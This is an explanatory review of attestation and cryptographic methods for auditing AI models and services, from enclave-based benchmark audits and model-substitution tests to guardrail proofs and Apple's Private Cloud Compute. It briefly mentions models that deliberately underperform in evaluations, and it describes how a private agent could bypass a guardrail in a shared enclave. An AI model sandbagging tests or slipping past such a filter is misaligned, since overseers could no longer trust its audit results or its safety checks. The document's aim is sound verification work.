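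The enclave does not seem to have affected the scores. The three runs on ordinary processors used the same compressed model, and their MMLU scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this range to the random sampling a language model uses to write an answer. The GPU run scored higher because of its greater precision and a different limit on input length. Some of the enclave run's answers counted as wrong because the scoring program could not read their format. Excluding them raises that run's accuracy to 57.4%.

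The toxicity counts are too small to tell the versions apart. The enclave run produced 12 toxic replies in 500, and the GPU run produced 13.

### Two figures for the cost

According to the paper's introduction, the benchmarks cost 2.2 times as much to run as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. Only the first figure is for the enclave, which cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 for the same cores without an enclave. The 21.7 matches the ratio of that $2.61 to the GPU's $0.12, so it compares a CPU without an enclave to the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

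Most of this difference comes from using a CPU for work that suits a GPU. The enclave itself reduced the speed by only 10%, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens a second. It still doubled the price because the researchers had to rent eight cores to use four, as part of the machine has to stay outside the enclave. They predicted that a GPU with its own TEE could reduce the overhead to about five times, although in 2025 such enclaves could not yet span several GPUs.

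### What an attested score leaves open

If the company has the compressed model audited but serves the full one, the score is for a different model from the one people use. The first attestation shows that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike. For an honest developer, the difference may be small. In a separate comparison, the 4-bit version of Llama got 56.2% of its readable MMLU answers right and the 8-bit version 57.5%. A dishonest developer could look for a model that behaves better when compressed. The design allows the company to avoid this problem by serving the compressed model too, but users would then get a somewhat worse model.

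The benchmark may also be poor. Outsiders can see from the digest that two models took the same test, but they cannot read the questions, so they have to rely on the regulator's judgment of them. If hardly any model could fail the test, the certificate would be authentic but useless. Schnabl and colleagues cite models that deliberately underperform in evaluations as one reason current audits can mislead. The enclave does not prevent this, because it records whatever the model does during the test.

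A company might also have many versions audited and advertise only the best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found one leading AI lab had tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the top score. A log that contained every audit would expose this. But the enclave can reach the log only through a network connection that the machine's operator controls, and Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that block messages. An operator could therefore keep a bad result out of the log, much as the letter-writing company could leave letters-B out of its training records.

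The prototype also requires everyone involved to trust AWS, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave normally protects its user unless the cloud company and the hardware manufacturer collude. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon is both, so it could defeat that protection alone. The prototype would still be useful for checking the letter-writing company, which cannot forge Amazon's signature, but it would be much less convincing in an audit of a model that Amazon had developed.

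### Repeating the audit on several vendors' hardware

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step separately on enclaves from several vendors. Each run would produce its own attestation, and people could choose later which vendor to trust. A cautious regulator could require all the attestations to agree, and a cheating company would then have to defeat every vendor's hardware.

The drawback is that every enclave receives a copy of the weights and the test. An attacker who breaks into any one of them can steal both. Suppose each vendor's enclave has a probability q of being insecure, independently of the others. With n vendors, the chance that all the enclaves are insecure is q^n, while the chance that at least one is insecure is

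1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 10%, a single enclave carries a 10% risk of a forged result and a 10% risk of a leak. With three vendors, the risk of forgery falls to 0.1% and the risk of a leak rises to 27%. The risk of forgery would probably fall less in practice, since different vendors' products can share a weakness.

A developer that already publishes its weights loses nothing by copying them to three enclaves, and if the benchmark is public too, the only drawback is the extra computing. For a company with a valuable secret model, the extra risk of a leak could easily outweigh the benefit.

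The regulator would also have to decide how close the scores must be. The prototype's three CPU runs differed by up to four percentage points on MMLU without any cheating, so requiring identical scores would not work unless the audit code removed the randomness.

### Laminator and attested property cards

A buyer or regulator might want to know more about a model than its audit score. Many developers publish a model card, a short document about the model's purpose, training and test results, and a datasheet that describes the training data. Readers normally have to trust the developer to be honest in both. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposed backing such documents with attestations a year before Attestable Audits. It also introduced the inference card, which states that a particular answer came from a particular model and input.

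In Laminator, a short program called a measurer runs inside an enclave and calculates one property. For accuracy, it runs the model on a test dataset and counts the correct answers. The attestation then binds the digests of the model and the dataset to the result. One of the fairness measures compares how often a model gives a negative answer to two groups of people:

| P(rejected, given group A) − P(rejected, given group B) |

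A lending model that rejects 30% of applicants from one group and 22% from the other would have a fairness score of 0.08. The verifier keeps a list of which measurers may certify which properties, so a developer cannot use its own program to sign a false score.

Matching digests link the cards. If the trained model in a training attestation has the same digest as the model in an accuracy attestation and an inference card, a customer can conclude that the answer came from a model with that training and accuracy. No program can calculate where a dataset came from or whether the people in it agreed to its use, so Laminator relies on certificates from trusted outsiders for those facts.

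Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on six small classifiers with up to 14.7 million parameters, using Intel's SGX enclaves and no GPU. Attestation added at most 0.32% to the training time and 0.35% to the time for an accuracy test. For single predictions, it added between 39% and 3,955%, because the hardware took 23 to 32 milliseconds to sign each one, and the smallest model needed less than a millisecond for the whole prediction. It is quicker to attest a signing key once and then use that key for every answer. By the paper's timings, this reduced the added time to between 17% and 117%. (The table prints these values as 0.17 and 1.17 under a heading that calls them percentages.)

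As with any attestation, the attested code may still be faulty. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differentially private training, where a developer can prove that it ran the program even if a bug breaks the privacy guarantee.

### PAL\*M and large language models

Laminator could not handle large language models, which need GPUs and often use more data than fits in an enclave's memory. Three of its creators worked on a successor, *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). *PAL\*M* combines Intel TDX, a TEE that protects an entire virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own TEE. The two chips set up an encrypted connection before work begins. Each attestation includes a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings, so a verifier can tell if the operator has substituted a GPU without these protections.

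Large datasets have to stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could change a record after the enclave had measured the file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, and a hash chain would give a different final digest for every order. PAL\*M instead turns each record's hash into a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime, which gives the same result in any order.

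Suppose three records have the numbers 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. The product is 105 in whatever order the numbers are multiplied, and dividing it by 11 leaves a remainder of 6. If the operator replaces the last record with one whose number is 8, the product becomes 120 and the remainder 10. The real prime has 2,048 bits, which makes it impractical to find a substitute that leaves the remainder unchanged. PAL\*M also adds each record's position to the record before hashing it, so the operator cannot supply record 9 when the program requests record 4. The method works only for operations that read every record exactly once.

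PAL\*M can attest training, fine-tuning, quantization, benchmark scores, and single answers or whole conversations. The next table shows how much time its measurements added. Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages for the slower operations than the table does, because they divide the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M instead of the time without it.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time |
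|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5.1% |
| MMLU test of Llama-3.1-8B, data in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 2.6% |
| MMLU test of Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| One answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
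| A session of 50 questions | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |

Attesting one answer takes so long because the enclave has to hash the entire 15 GB model. In a session of 50 questions, it hashes the model only once. Measurement also adds a lot of time to simple operations on a big dataset. Calculating statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes under PAL\*M with the data on disk, compared with 332 minutes without PAL\*M.

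Using GPUs, PAL\*M tested an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B on all 57 MMLU subjects in about eight minutes, so an auditor with this hardware would not need to use a compressed version of a model that size.

If the letter-writing company fine-tuned its model under PAL\*M, the attestation would bind the digests of the original model, the training data, the settings and the finished model. As with AIBoMGen, an auditor who knew the digest of letters-A would spot a run that used letters-B. But the company could train a model on letters-B elsewhere, then submit it as the original model for an attested run on letters-A. The attestation would be accurate, but the finished model would still have learned from letters-B. The auditor could rule this out only by insisting on an original model with a known history, such as a public model whose digest anyone can look up.

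Chantasantitam and colleagues also consider a provider that runs a model several times and submits only the answer it likes best. They suggest that verifiers either publish nonces that expire, which leaves little time for extra attempts, or ask for attestations of whole conversations. A regulator could use expiring nonces in audits too, by giving each developer one that is valid only for about as long as one test takes.

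The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways an attacker could break a protocol's security rules. The check confirmed that a dishonest operator cannot forge or reuse an attestation. The analysis assumes that the chips work as their makers describe, and it does not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

### The cost of a GPU's confidential mode

The times without PAL\*M in the table come from a machine running in confidential mode, so the table doesn't show that mode's overhead. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured this overhead by running two language models on one H100 with confidential mode on and off.

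| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, ordinary mode | 1,459 | 994 |
| Tokens per second, confidential mode | 1,239 | 820 |
| Extra wait for the first token | 21.8% | 27.8% |

At the same hourly rent, a token in confidential mode would cost 17.7% more for Mistral and 21.1% more for Qwen. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests. These increases are far below the factor of 48 in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype and below the factor of five that they predicted for GPUs.

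Trask and colleagues give a lower overhead, less than 5%, for the same type of Google Cloud machine, citing an article by NVIDIA, the GPU's manufacturer. Wang and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the slowdown, but they cite earlier research that pointed to data transfer between the processor and GPU, so the overhead may vary a good deal with the workload. Wang and colleagues tested only two models on a single GPU. They also disabled Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, so their results are not for a fully secured system.

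### A first test of a commercial model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) noted that researchers had run mutually confidential tests on a small language model, but judged that the technique had to become much more efficient to be practical for the most advanced models. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced such a test of a commercial model whose weights are secret. Trask and colleagues describe how outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google Cloud with an H100 GPU.

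The prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, decrypted the model's answers and evaluated them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The paper does not report the scores. If the evaluators had used Google's normal interface, Google would have received the prompts in plain text and could have trained later models on them, even by accident.

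Both sides also wanted to hide parts of their code, which makes it hard for either to be sure that the other's program will not copy secrets out of the enclave. The design lets each side redact sensitive passages while software checks that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. This did not fully work in the pilot because Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace. As a result, the evaluators could not inspect or check all of the code, a limitation that AVERI knew about and accepted.

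Google also signed and verified the attestation reports. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot build an identical copy from it because the build uses private signing keys. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google for part of the assurance that their prompts stayed hidden from it. Trask and colleagues plan to work on these weaknesses. They now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

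The pilot corresponds to the second of Schnabl and colleagues' three protocols. The operator shuts down the enclave after the test, and the paper describes no way for Gemini users to check that the model answering them has the same weights as the one the evaluators tested.

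## Proving which model and guardrail answered a request

Customers of other AI services also have to take the provider's word for which model answers a request. A provider can bill a customer for an expensive model, run a cheaper one and write the expensive model's name in its log. Researchers call this model substitution. A hash chain only makes later changes to the false entry detectable.

### Evidence from unofficial resellers

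*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. (An API is the interface one program uses to send requests to another.) The study found 17 such services that had been used in 187 research papers. It tested three of them by fingerprinting, in which an auditor sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models.

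Of the 24 combinations of service and model tested, 11 failed. One service's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and two services' GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, another small one.

A fingerprint can be wrong, though the method gave the right verdict 96% of the time on six test services whose models the researchers knew. Four of the 11 failures also matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, a substitution a reseller would have little reason to make. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a conclusion about the model's identity but does not prove it or establish intent.

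Passing the test does not guarantee good service either. Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right fingerprint on all three services, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% on Google's own service. The researchers could not determine the cause.

### Testing a service from the outside

Official providers have a motive to substitute models too, because large models are expensive to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers four kinds of substitute: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized version of the advertised model, a model from another family, and a fine-tuned variant. Some substitutions may be well meant, for example when a provider redirects requests from an overloaded server.

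Cai and colleagues first tried to recognize models by their writing. In earlier research, a trained classifier had distinguished different models' texts with about 98% accuracy, and texts from larger and smaller models of one family with about 80%. Cai's team trained similar classifiers to tell four models from their own 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training texts for each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, which is no better than guessing.

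Asking a model to identify itself works no better for this purpose. The models usually named their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or precision got a reliable answer. A provider can also instruct a model to give a different name.

The third method, model equality testing, compares many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model. Write x and x′ for two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ for two from the service, and k for the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. With E for an average over many pairs, the test computes

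MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)].

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. The auditor adds these two averages and subtracts twice the average agreement between an answer from the copy and one from the service. If that agreement is also 12, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If it is only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor pools the answers, splits them randomly into two groups 1,000 times, and counts how often the result is at least 6.

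Cai and colleagues set the test so that an honest provider would fail it 5% of the time. It detected 8-bit versions of the smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, so a cheating provider was hardly more likely to fail than an honest one. The test did better on larger models until the provider mixed the substitute's answers with genuine ones.

A provider might also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. The auditor would then get good results while ordinary customers got a cheaper one.

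Some services return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token it wrote. These numbers reveal much more than the text does, but in March 2025, four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not provide them. The first version of their paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, from April 2025, rated using log probabilities as the strongest software method where they were available. But the later conference version concludes that ordinary variation between runs defeats the method in production, and that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable".

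*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents another such test, designed to detect quantized and fine-tuned substitutes. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts. An outside test needs genuine answers from the claimed model for comparison. An auditor can get these by running an open model independently, but the only source for a secret model may be the provider under suspicion.

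### Why Cai and colleagues turn to enclaves

A TEE makes comparing answers unnecessary, because an enclave can sign each answer together with a digest of the model, as in Laminator's inference cards. The enclave in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) saves time by collecting several results in a Merkle tree, so that one hardware signature covers them all.

Zero-knowledge proofs could provide similar evidence without trusted hardware, but Cai and colleagues consider them too slow for large models and describe the performance overhead of TEEs as modest. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20% for an NVIDIA H100, close to what Wang and colleagues measured.

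The provider has to agree to this. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found in September that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer attested answers through their APIs, although both companies sell the underlying technology. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such service. The survey estimates that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it.

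### IMMACULATE: auditing a sample of requests

Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE for providers that do not want to replace their GPUs. It relies on random checks, as AFTUNE does for training, and has the same rounding problem. Small rounding differences between two honest runs of the same model can lead to different words and then to entirely different texts.

IMMACULATE therefore compares the calculations behind each word. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. The check has five steps:

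1. The provider publishes a digest of the full-precision version of the advertised model.
2. While answering a request, the provider's server records the logits, or just the highest-ranked tokens, and sends the customer a digest of this record with the answer.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. Once an answer arrives, the auditor asks for proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model on the same request and makes it follow the tokens already chosen, so the two runs cannot drift apart. A verifiable computation, which produces evidence that a program ran correctly, measures the distance between the two sets of logits at every token.
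5. The auditor flags the request if the distance is large at too many tokens.

One measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the full-precision model gives them probabilities of 64% and 36%. If the provider's record lists 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.06. If it lists 85% and 15%, the distance is 0.21. In tests on two models, distances above 0.1 were rare in honest runs.

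| What the provider ran | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B at 16 bits, as advertised | 0.017% | under 0.001% (estimate) |
| Llama-3-70B at 8 bits | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| Llama-3-8B instead of Llama-3-70B | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B at 16 bits, as advertised | 0.17% | under 0.001% (estimate) |
| Qwen3-32B at 8 bits | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B instead of Qwen3-32B | 28% | 96–97% |

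The ranges cover three sets of questions. The researchers observed no false alarms, but they had only a few thousand requests, so they estimated the false-alarm rate with a statistical model of rare events.

A low detection rate per request is enough if the auditor makes many checks. Let α be the share of requests on which the provider cheats and s the chance that an audit flags a dishonest answer. For the chance of missing every dishonest answer to be η, the auditor needs

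N = ln η / ln(1 − α·s)

audits. With α = 10%, s = 1% and η = 5%, this gives about 3,000, however many requests the provider handles in total.

Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits a day and concluding that a provider is cheating only if at least four requests fail, so that one false alarm doesn't condemn an honest provider. An honest provider would then fail less than once in ten million days. A provider that cheats on 10% of requests would fail on about 35% of days and would have roughly a 1 in 500,000 chance of passing every day for a month.

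### What IMMACULATE assumes about the provider

The 10% figure is an assumption. Guo and colleagues suppose that a rational provider cheats to save computing costs or to overcharge, so it has to cheat often for the savings to matter. If it used an 8-bit model for only 1% of requests, and an audit flagged 1% of those, the same daily rule would have less than a 1% chance of catching it over a month. Outright substitution is easier to catch. At the 42% rate in the table, a provider that sent 1% of requests to the much smaller Llama model would almost certainly fail on the first day.

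The economic assumption does not cover a provider with another motive, such as wanting to give one customer a manipulated model. Such a provider could be willing to use extra computing power, and the manipulation might affect so few requests that random audits would never include one. The audits also require that the provider cannot tell the auditor from other customers, or it could answer only the auditor honestly.

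IMMACULATE is also meant to catch a provider that bills for more tokens than the model produced. Customers cannot easily check this, because some services charge for reasoning they don't show. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that overbilling is a special case of model substitution, and they did not test it separately.

Recording the logits slowed the service by 0.3–1.0%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, which is practical only because the auditor requests few proofs.

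Guo and colleagues' prototype produces its proofs in an enclave on an Intel processor, although they present the method as independent of trusted hardware. The prototype does not need a TEE on the GPU. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the enclave, but the zero-knowledge systems they review handle only whole-number arithmetic and are much slower.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) has since adapted such proofs to the number formats that providers use in practice. The provider proves a random sample of the calculations behind a response, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. For a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, producing a proof took 450 seconds on a GPU and checking it took about 10 milliseconds. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would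 require about 6.6 times as much work per proof.

### AEX: a signed link between request and response

*AEX* (Guan, March 2026) proposes adding a digital signature to the responses of an existing API, without using an enclave or a proof of computation. The customer's program requests an attestation, which here means a signed statement from software. The service puts the request and the response into a standard format, so that differences in spacing do not matter, and hashes each one. It then signs the two hashes together and attaches the signature to the response. The customer recomputes both hashes and checks the signature with the signer's public key.

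Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. For these answers, AEX builds a hash chain that starts from the request's digest and adds one piece at a time. The final signature covers the last value in the chain, so the customer can also tell if somebody has cut off the end of the answer. If a trusted intermediary has to alter a request, for example to add standard instructions, it signs a receipt that links the original request to the altered one.

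This would help against the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues studied. Suppose the bank with the mortgage chatbot buys access to a model through a reseller and accepts only answers that the model's developer has signed. A reseller that runs another model cannot produce the developer's signature. It could still sign answers with its own key, so the bank must decide in advance whose signatures it trusts.

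The signature does not help if the developer cheats. The developer can run a cheaper model, then hash and sign its answer. Every check succeeds because that answer was sent in response to that request. Guan acknowledges that if the signer is malicious, the attestation proves only that this signer signed the relation between request and response. AEX also cannot show which weights the provider used or whether it added hidden instructions. Song rejects signed receipts because they are "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

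A signature is useful to a customer even when the signed statement is false. AEX signs the whole response, including the model's name if the response contains it. If an employee or a later investigation revealed that a different model had answered, the provider could not deny having made the false claim.

Guan tested AEX on one computer with a simulated provider and no language model. A simple response took 2.3 milliseconds, including 0.5 milliseconds for checking, so the signatures would add little to the seconds a real model takes to respond.

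The intermediary can also run in an enclave. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attested gateway that forwards requests to an outside provider and signs a record of each exchange. In a trial with 30 live requests, the record listed the model as gpt-5.5. The gateway's enclave does not extend to the provider's servers, so a customer must still trust the provider to report the model correctly.

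### Proof-of-Guardrail: attesting that a filter ran

A service's answers also depend on its guardrails. A company can advertise a guardrail and switch it off to save time or money, and customers would see no difference in most answers. In the bank's audit trail, an entry for each blocked request would show that the guardrail was working then, but a lack of such entries could mean either that nothing needed blocking or that the guardrail was off.

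Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this problem for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans tasks and uses software tools to carry them out. The agent's developer wants to keep its instructions secret, and the user wants evidence that a particular public filter checked the answer. The protocol uses remote attestation:

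1. The developer starts an enclave with a public program, called a wrapper, that contains the guardrail and its settings. The hardware measures this program.
2. The developer then loads the private agent into the enclave. The measurement does not cover the agent.
3. When a user sends a request, the wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail.
4. The wrapper hashes the request and the answer together, and the hardware signs this digest along with the measurement.
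5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public source code, and checks the digest against the request and answer.

The wrapper also controls the agent's only connection to a language model, so the agent cannot generate text by another route. In the researchers' tests, the user's check detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to an attestation and all 100 changes to an answer.

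The prototype runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with GPT-5.1 as the agent's model. The researchers tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki looks up an answer's factual claims on the web.

| Operation | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing an answer, same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
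| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing an answer, same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing the attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The paper gives an average overhead of 34%, which matches the mean of the first two rows, but the mean of all four is 30%. Both figures are approximate because the times varied a lot between answers. Jin, Duan and colleagues attribute the delay to encryption and to the extra software that handles the enclave's network traffic.

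The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, or about $138 a month. That is 18.5 times the cost of a small server that could run the agent without an enclave, which is about $7.50 a month. The enclave needs a larger machine because it keeps its whole operating system and all the guardrail software in memory.

In a demonstration, the researchers put the agent on the messaging service Telegram, where a user asks whether to invest $20,000 of savings in a new cryptocurrency. The agent advises against it and supplies an attestation on request. The demonstration version hashes only the answer, so someone could present that answer and its valid proof as the reply to a different question. The full protocol would prevent this.

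### A filter that ran and a filter that worked

A valid proof shows that the measured program handled the answer, but not that the guardrail judged it correctly. Jin, Duan and colleagues tested the guardrail Llama Guard on messages from ToxicChat. It recognized 54% of the unsafe messages, and 59% of the messages it flagged were actually unsafe.

At that rate, the guardrail would miss 46 of every 100 unsafe answers, and each of those could reach a user with an authentic proof that the guardrail had run. Loki did better but still missed 19% of false claims.

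The paper therefore warns developers not to advertise the proof as evidence that an agent is safe. In its example, a financial news agent misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. Because the guardrail must be public for users to compute its measurement, a malicious developer can also study it for weaknesses. A guardrail may also fail to check for the relevant problem. The mortgage chatbot's unsuitable advice contained nothing toxic, so a content filter could have worked as designed and still passed it.

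The prototype cannot fully prove even that the filter ran, because the filter's model, Llama Guard, runs outside the enclave. The wrapper sends the text to an outside service, OpenRouter, and acts on the reply. The attestation covers the code that makes this call, and encryption can confirm that the call reached OpenRouter, but neither proves which model OpenRouter used. If OpenRouter substituted a cheaper model, the user's check would still succeed. Jin, Duan and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether they trust such services. Running the filter's model in an attested enclave would solve this problem but would require more computing.

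The private agent is another risk because it shares the enclave with the guardrail and nobody outside has inspected it. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run its own commands there, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. The researchers suggest letting developers load only written instructions, not executable code, after the enclave starts.

They also recommend that users insist on proofs for guardrails that have done well in independent tests. Most users will not be able to judge a guardrail from its source code, so they would have to rely on researchers and public benchmarks to learn which ones are good enough.

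## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a public software log that devices enforce

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs Apple's larger AI models when a task is too demanding for the user's own phone or computer. Unlike most of the designs described so far, it is in everyday use. In *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 description of the design, Apple promises that devices will send data only to servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log. The device checks this proof before it sends a request, whereas Proof-of-Guardrail's users receive their evidence with the answer, after the agent has already read their request.

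### One request, from phone to server

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarize an email, and the phone passes the task to PCC.

1. The phone already holds tokens that show it may use the service. Apple issues them with blind signatures, a method in which the signer approves a token without seeing it. Apple therefore cannot tell later which user a token came from.
2. The phone contacts PCC through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, proposes a small group of servers without knowing who is asking.
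3. The phone checks each server's attestation. Apple must have certified the server's key, and the measurements of its software must match a release in the public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request and makes the decryption key available only to the servers that passed. The relay and the load balancer cannot read the email.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

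To keep a server's software from changing after attestation, Apple lets its servers run only code that Apple has signed and that the Secure Enclave, a security processor inside Apple's chips, has loaded. Nobody can add code while the server is running. Apple also left out remote login and debugging tools, which administrators of ordinary servers use to repair faults and could use to copy data. Each time a server restarts, the Secure Enclave replaces the encryption key for the server's data storage, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

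Apple's revised security guide covers "transitive trust", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. In this arrangement, a PCC server checks other servers' attestations on the phone's behalf, so the phone no longer checks every machine itself. The phone relies on the first server's software to turn away machines that fail the check.

### Why the log matters to the operator

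An operator can switch off FG-Trac's hooks and the training program will run just as well. Apple could also install software on its servers that is not in the public log, but users' devices would not send data to it, so Apple would have to list the software in the log to read people's requests.

That would leave lasting evidence, because the log is append-only and Apple could not remove the entry afterwards without someone noticing. Apple promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first. Until then, outsiders may have only the measurements, which do not reveal what the software does. A harmful release could handle requests for up to three months before anyone outside Apple could examine it.

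This arrangement works because the user has data the operator needs. The letter-writing company, by contrast, already holds letters-B in readable form and can train on them wherever it likes. If its customers' devices had encrypted each letter so that only an approved program could read it, the company could not have given the letters to another program.

### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

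Web browsers have enforced public logs in a similar way for years. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the site's public key. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Browsers accepted the certificates, and the sites' owners had no routine way to discover them.

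Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs built on Merkle trees. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. Chrome and Safari have required these timestamps for newly issued public certificates since 2018. These browsers therefore reject a false certificate that an authority keeps out of the logs, and the website's owner can find one that is logged.

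The logs must also show everybody the same entries. Otherwise, a dishonest log operator could show the false certificate to a victim's browser and hide it from the website's owner. Apple therefore accepts a log for use on its devices only if the log never presents conflicting versions of its Merkle tree.

PCC applies the same idea to software, but two differences make it a weaker check on Apple. First, a bank can immediately recognize a certificate it never ordered, but somebody has to study a large program to discover that a PCC release misuses data. Second, browser makers and certificate authorities are usually separate companies, while Apple writes the server software, runs the log and writes the phone software that consults it. A dishonest Apple could in principle send out a phone update that skips the check, so researchers have to examine the phone's software too.

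### What outsiders can inspect

Apple publishes the compiled software for every production release, and anyone can compare it with the measurements in the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes further help for researchers:

- a security guide that explains the design and how it should withstand various attacks
- a virtual research environment, which runs a slightly modified version of the server software on a Mac and lets researchers alter it and send requests to demonstration models
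- tools that check whether the log is consistent
- source code for some important components, under a limited licence.

Apple also pays rewards for reports of security flaws, up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets the attacker run any code with any permissions.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone. They confirmed that both devices use the PCC protocol and identified the background program that checks servers' attestations. They also found that the compiled programs lack labels that would make them easier to understand, and that outsiders cannot compile Apple's published source code into the program that Apple distributes. Schnabl and colleagues, however, cite Apple's cloud as a model for publishing build instructions.

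Dittmar and colleagues then altered the access tokens on their own devices. A token meant for one request worked between two and five times. Apple's documentation describes a check that this single-use token derives from a longer-lived one, but the service accepted the two tokens when they came from different machines. The published source code verifies the longer-lived token's signature, but the real servers accepted a token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros.

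None of these tests exposed another person's data, and a request still needed a valid one-time token. But the tests show that reading the published source code is not enough to learn how the service behaves, because a check in the code can be inactive in production.

### What outsiders take on trust

The measurement is meaningful only if it comes from a genuine server whose key never leaves the Secure Enclave. Apple makes the chip and certifies the key. If Apple certified a key it had created outside the Enclave, a phone could accept an ordinary computer as a PCC server and send it a request that the computer could decrypt. The software log would not reveal this, because the computer could report the measurements of a legitimate release.

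Apple's safeguards against this are mostly procedures. During manufacturing, it takes high-resolution photographs of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again at the data centre, and a third-party observer monitors the process. A phone encrypts each request for only a few servers, so an intruder who captured one server could read only a small share of requests. The intruder also could not target a particular user, because the load balancer does not know whose request it is. This protects users better against an outside attacker than against Apple itself.

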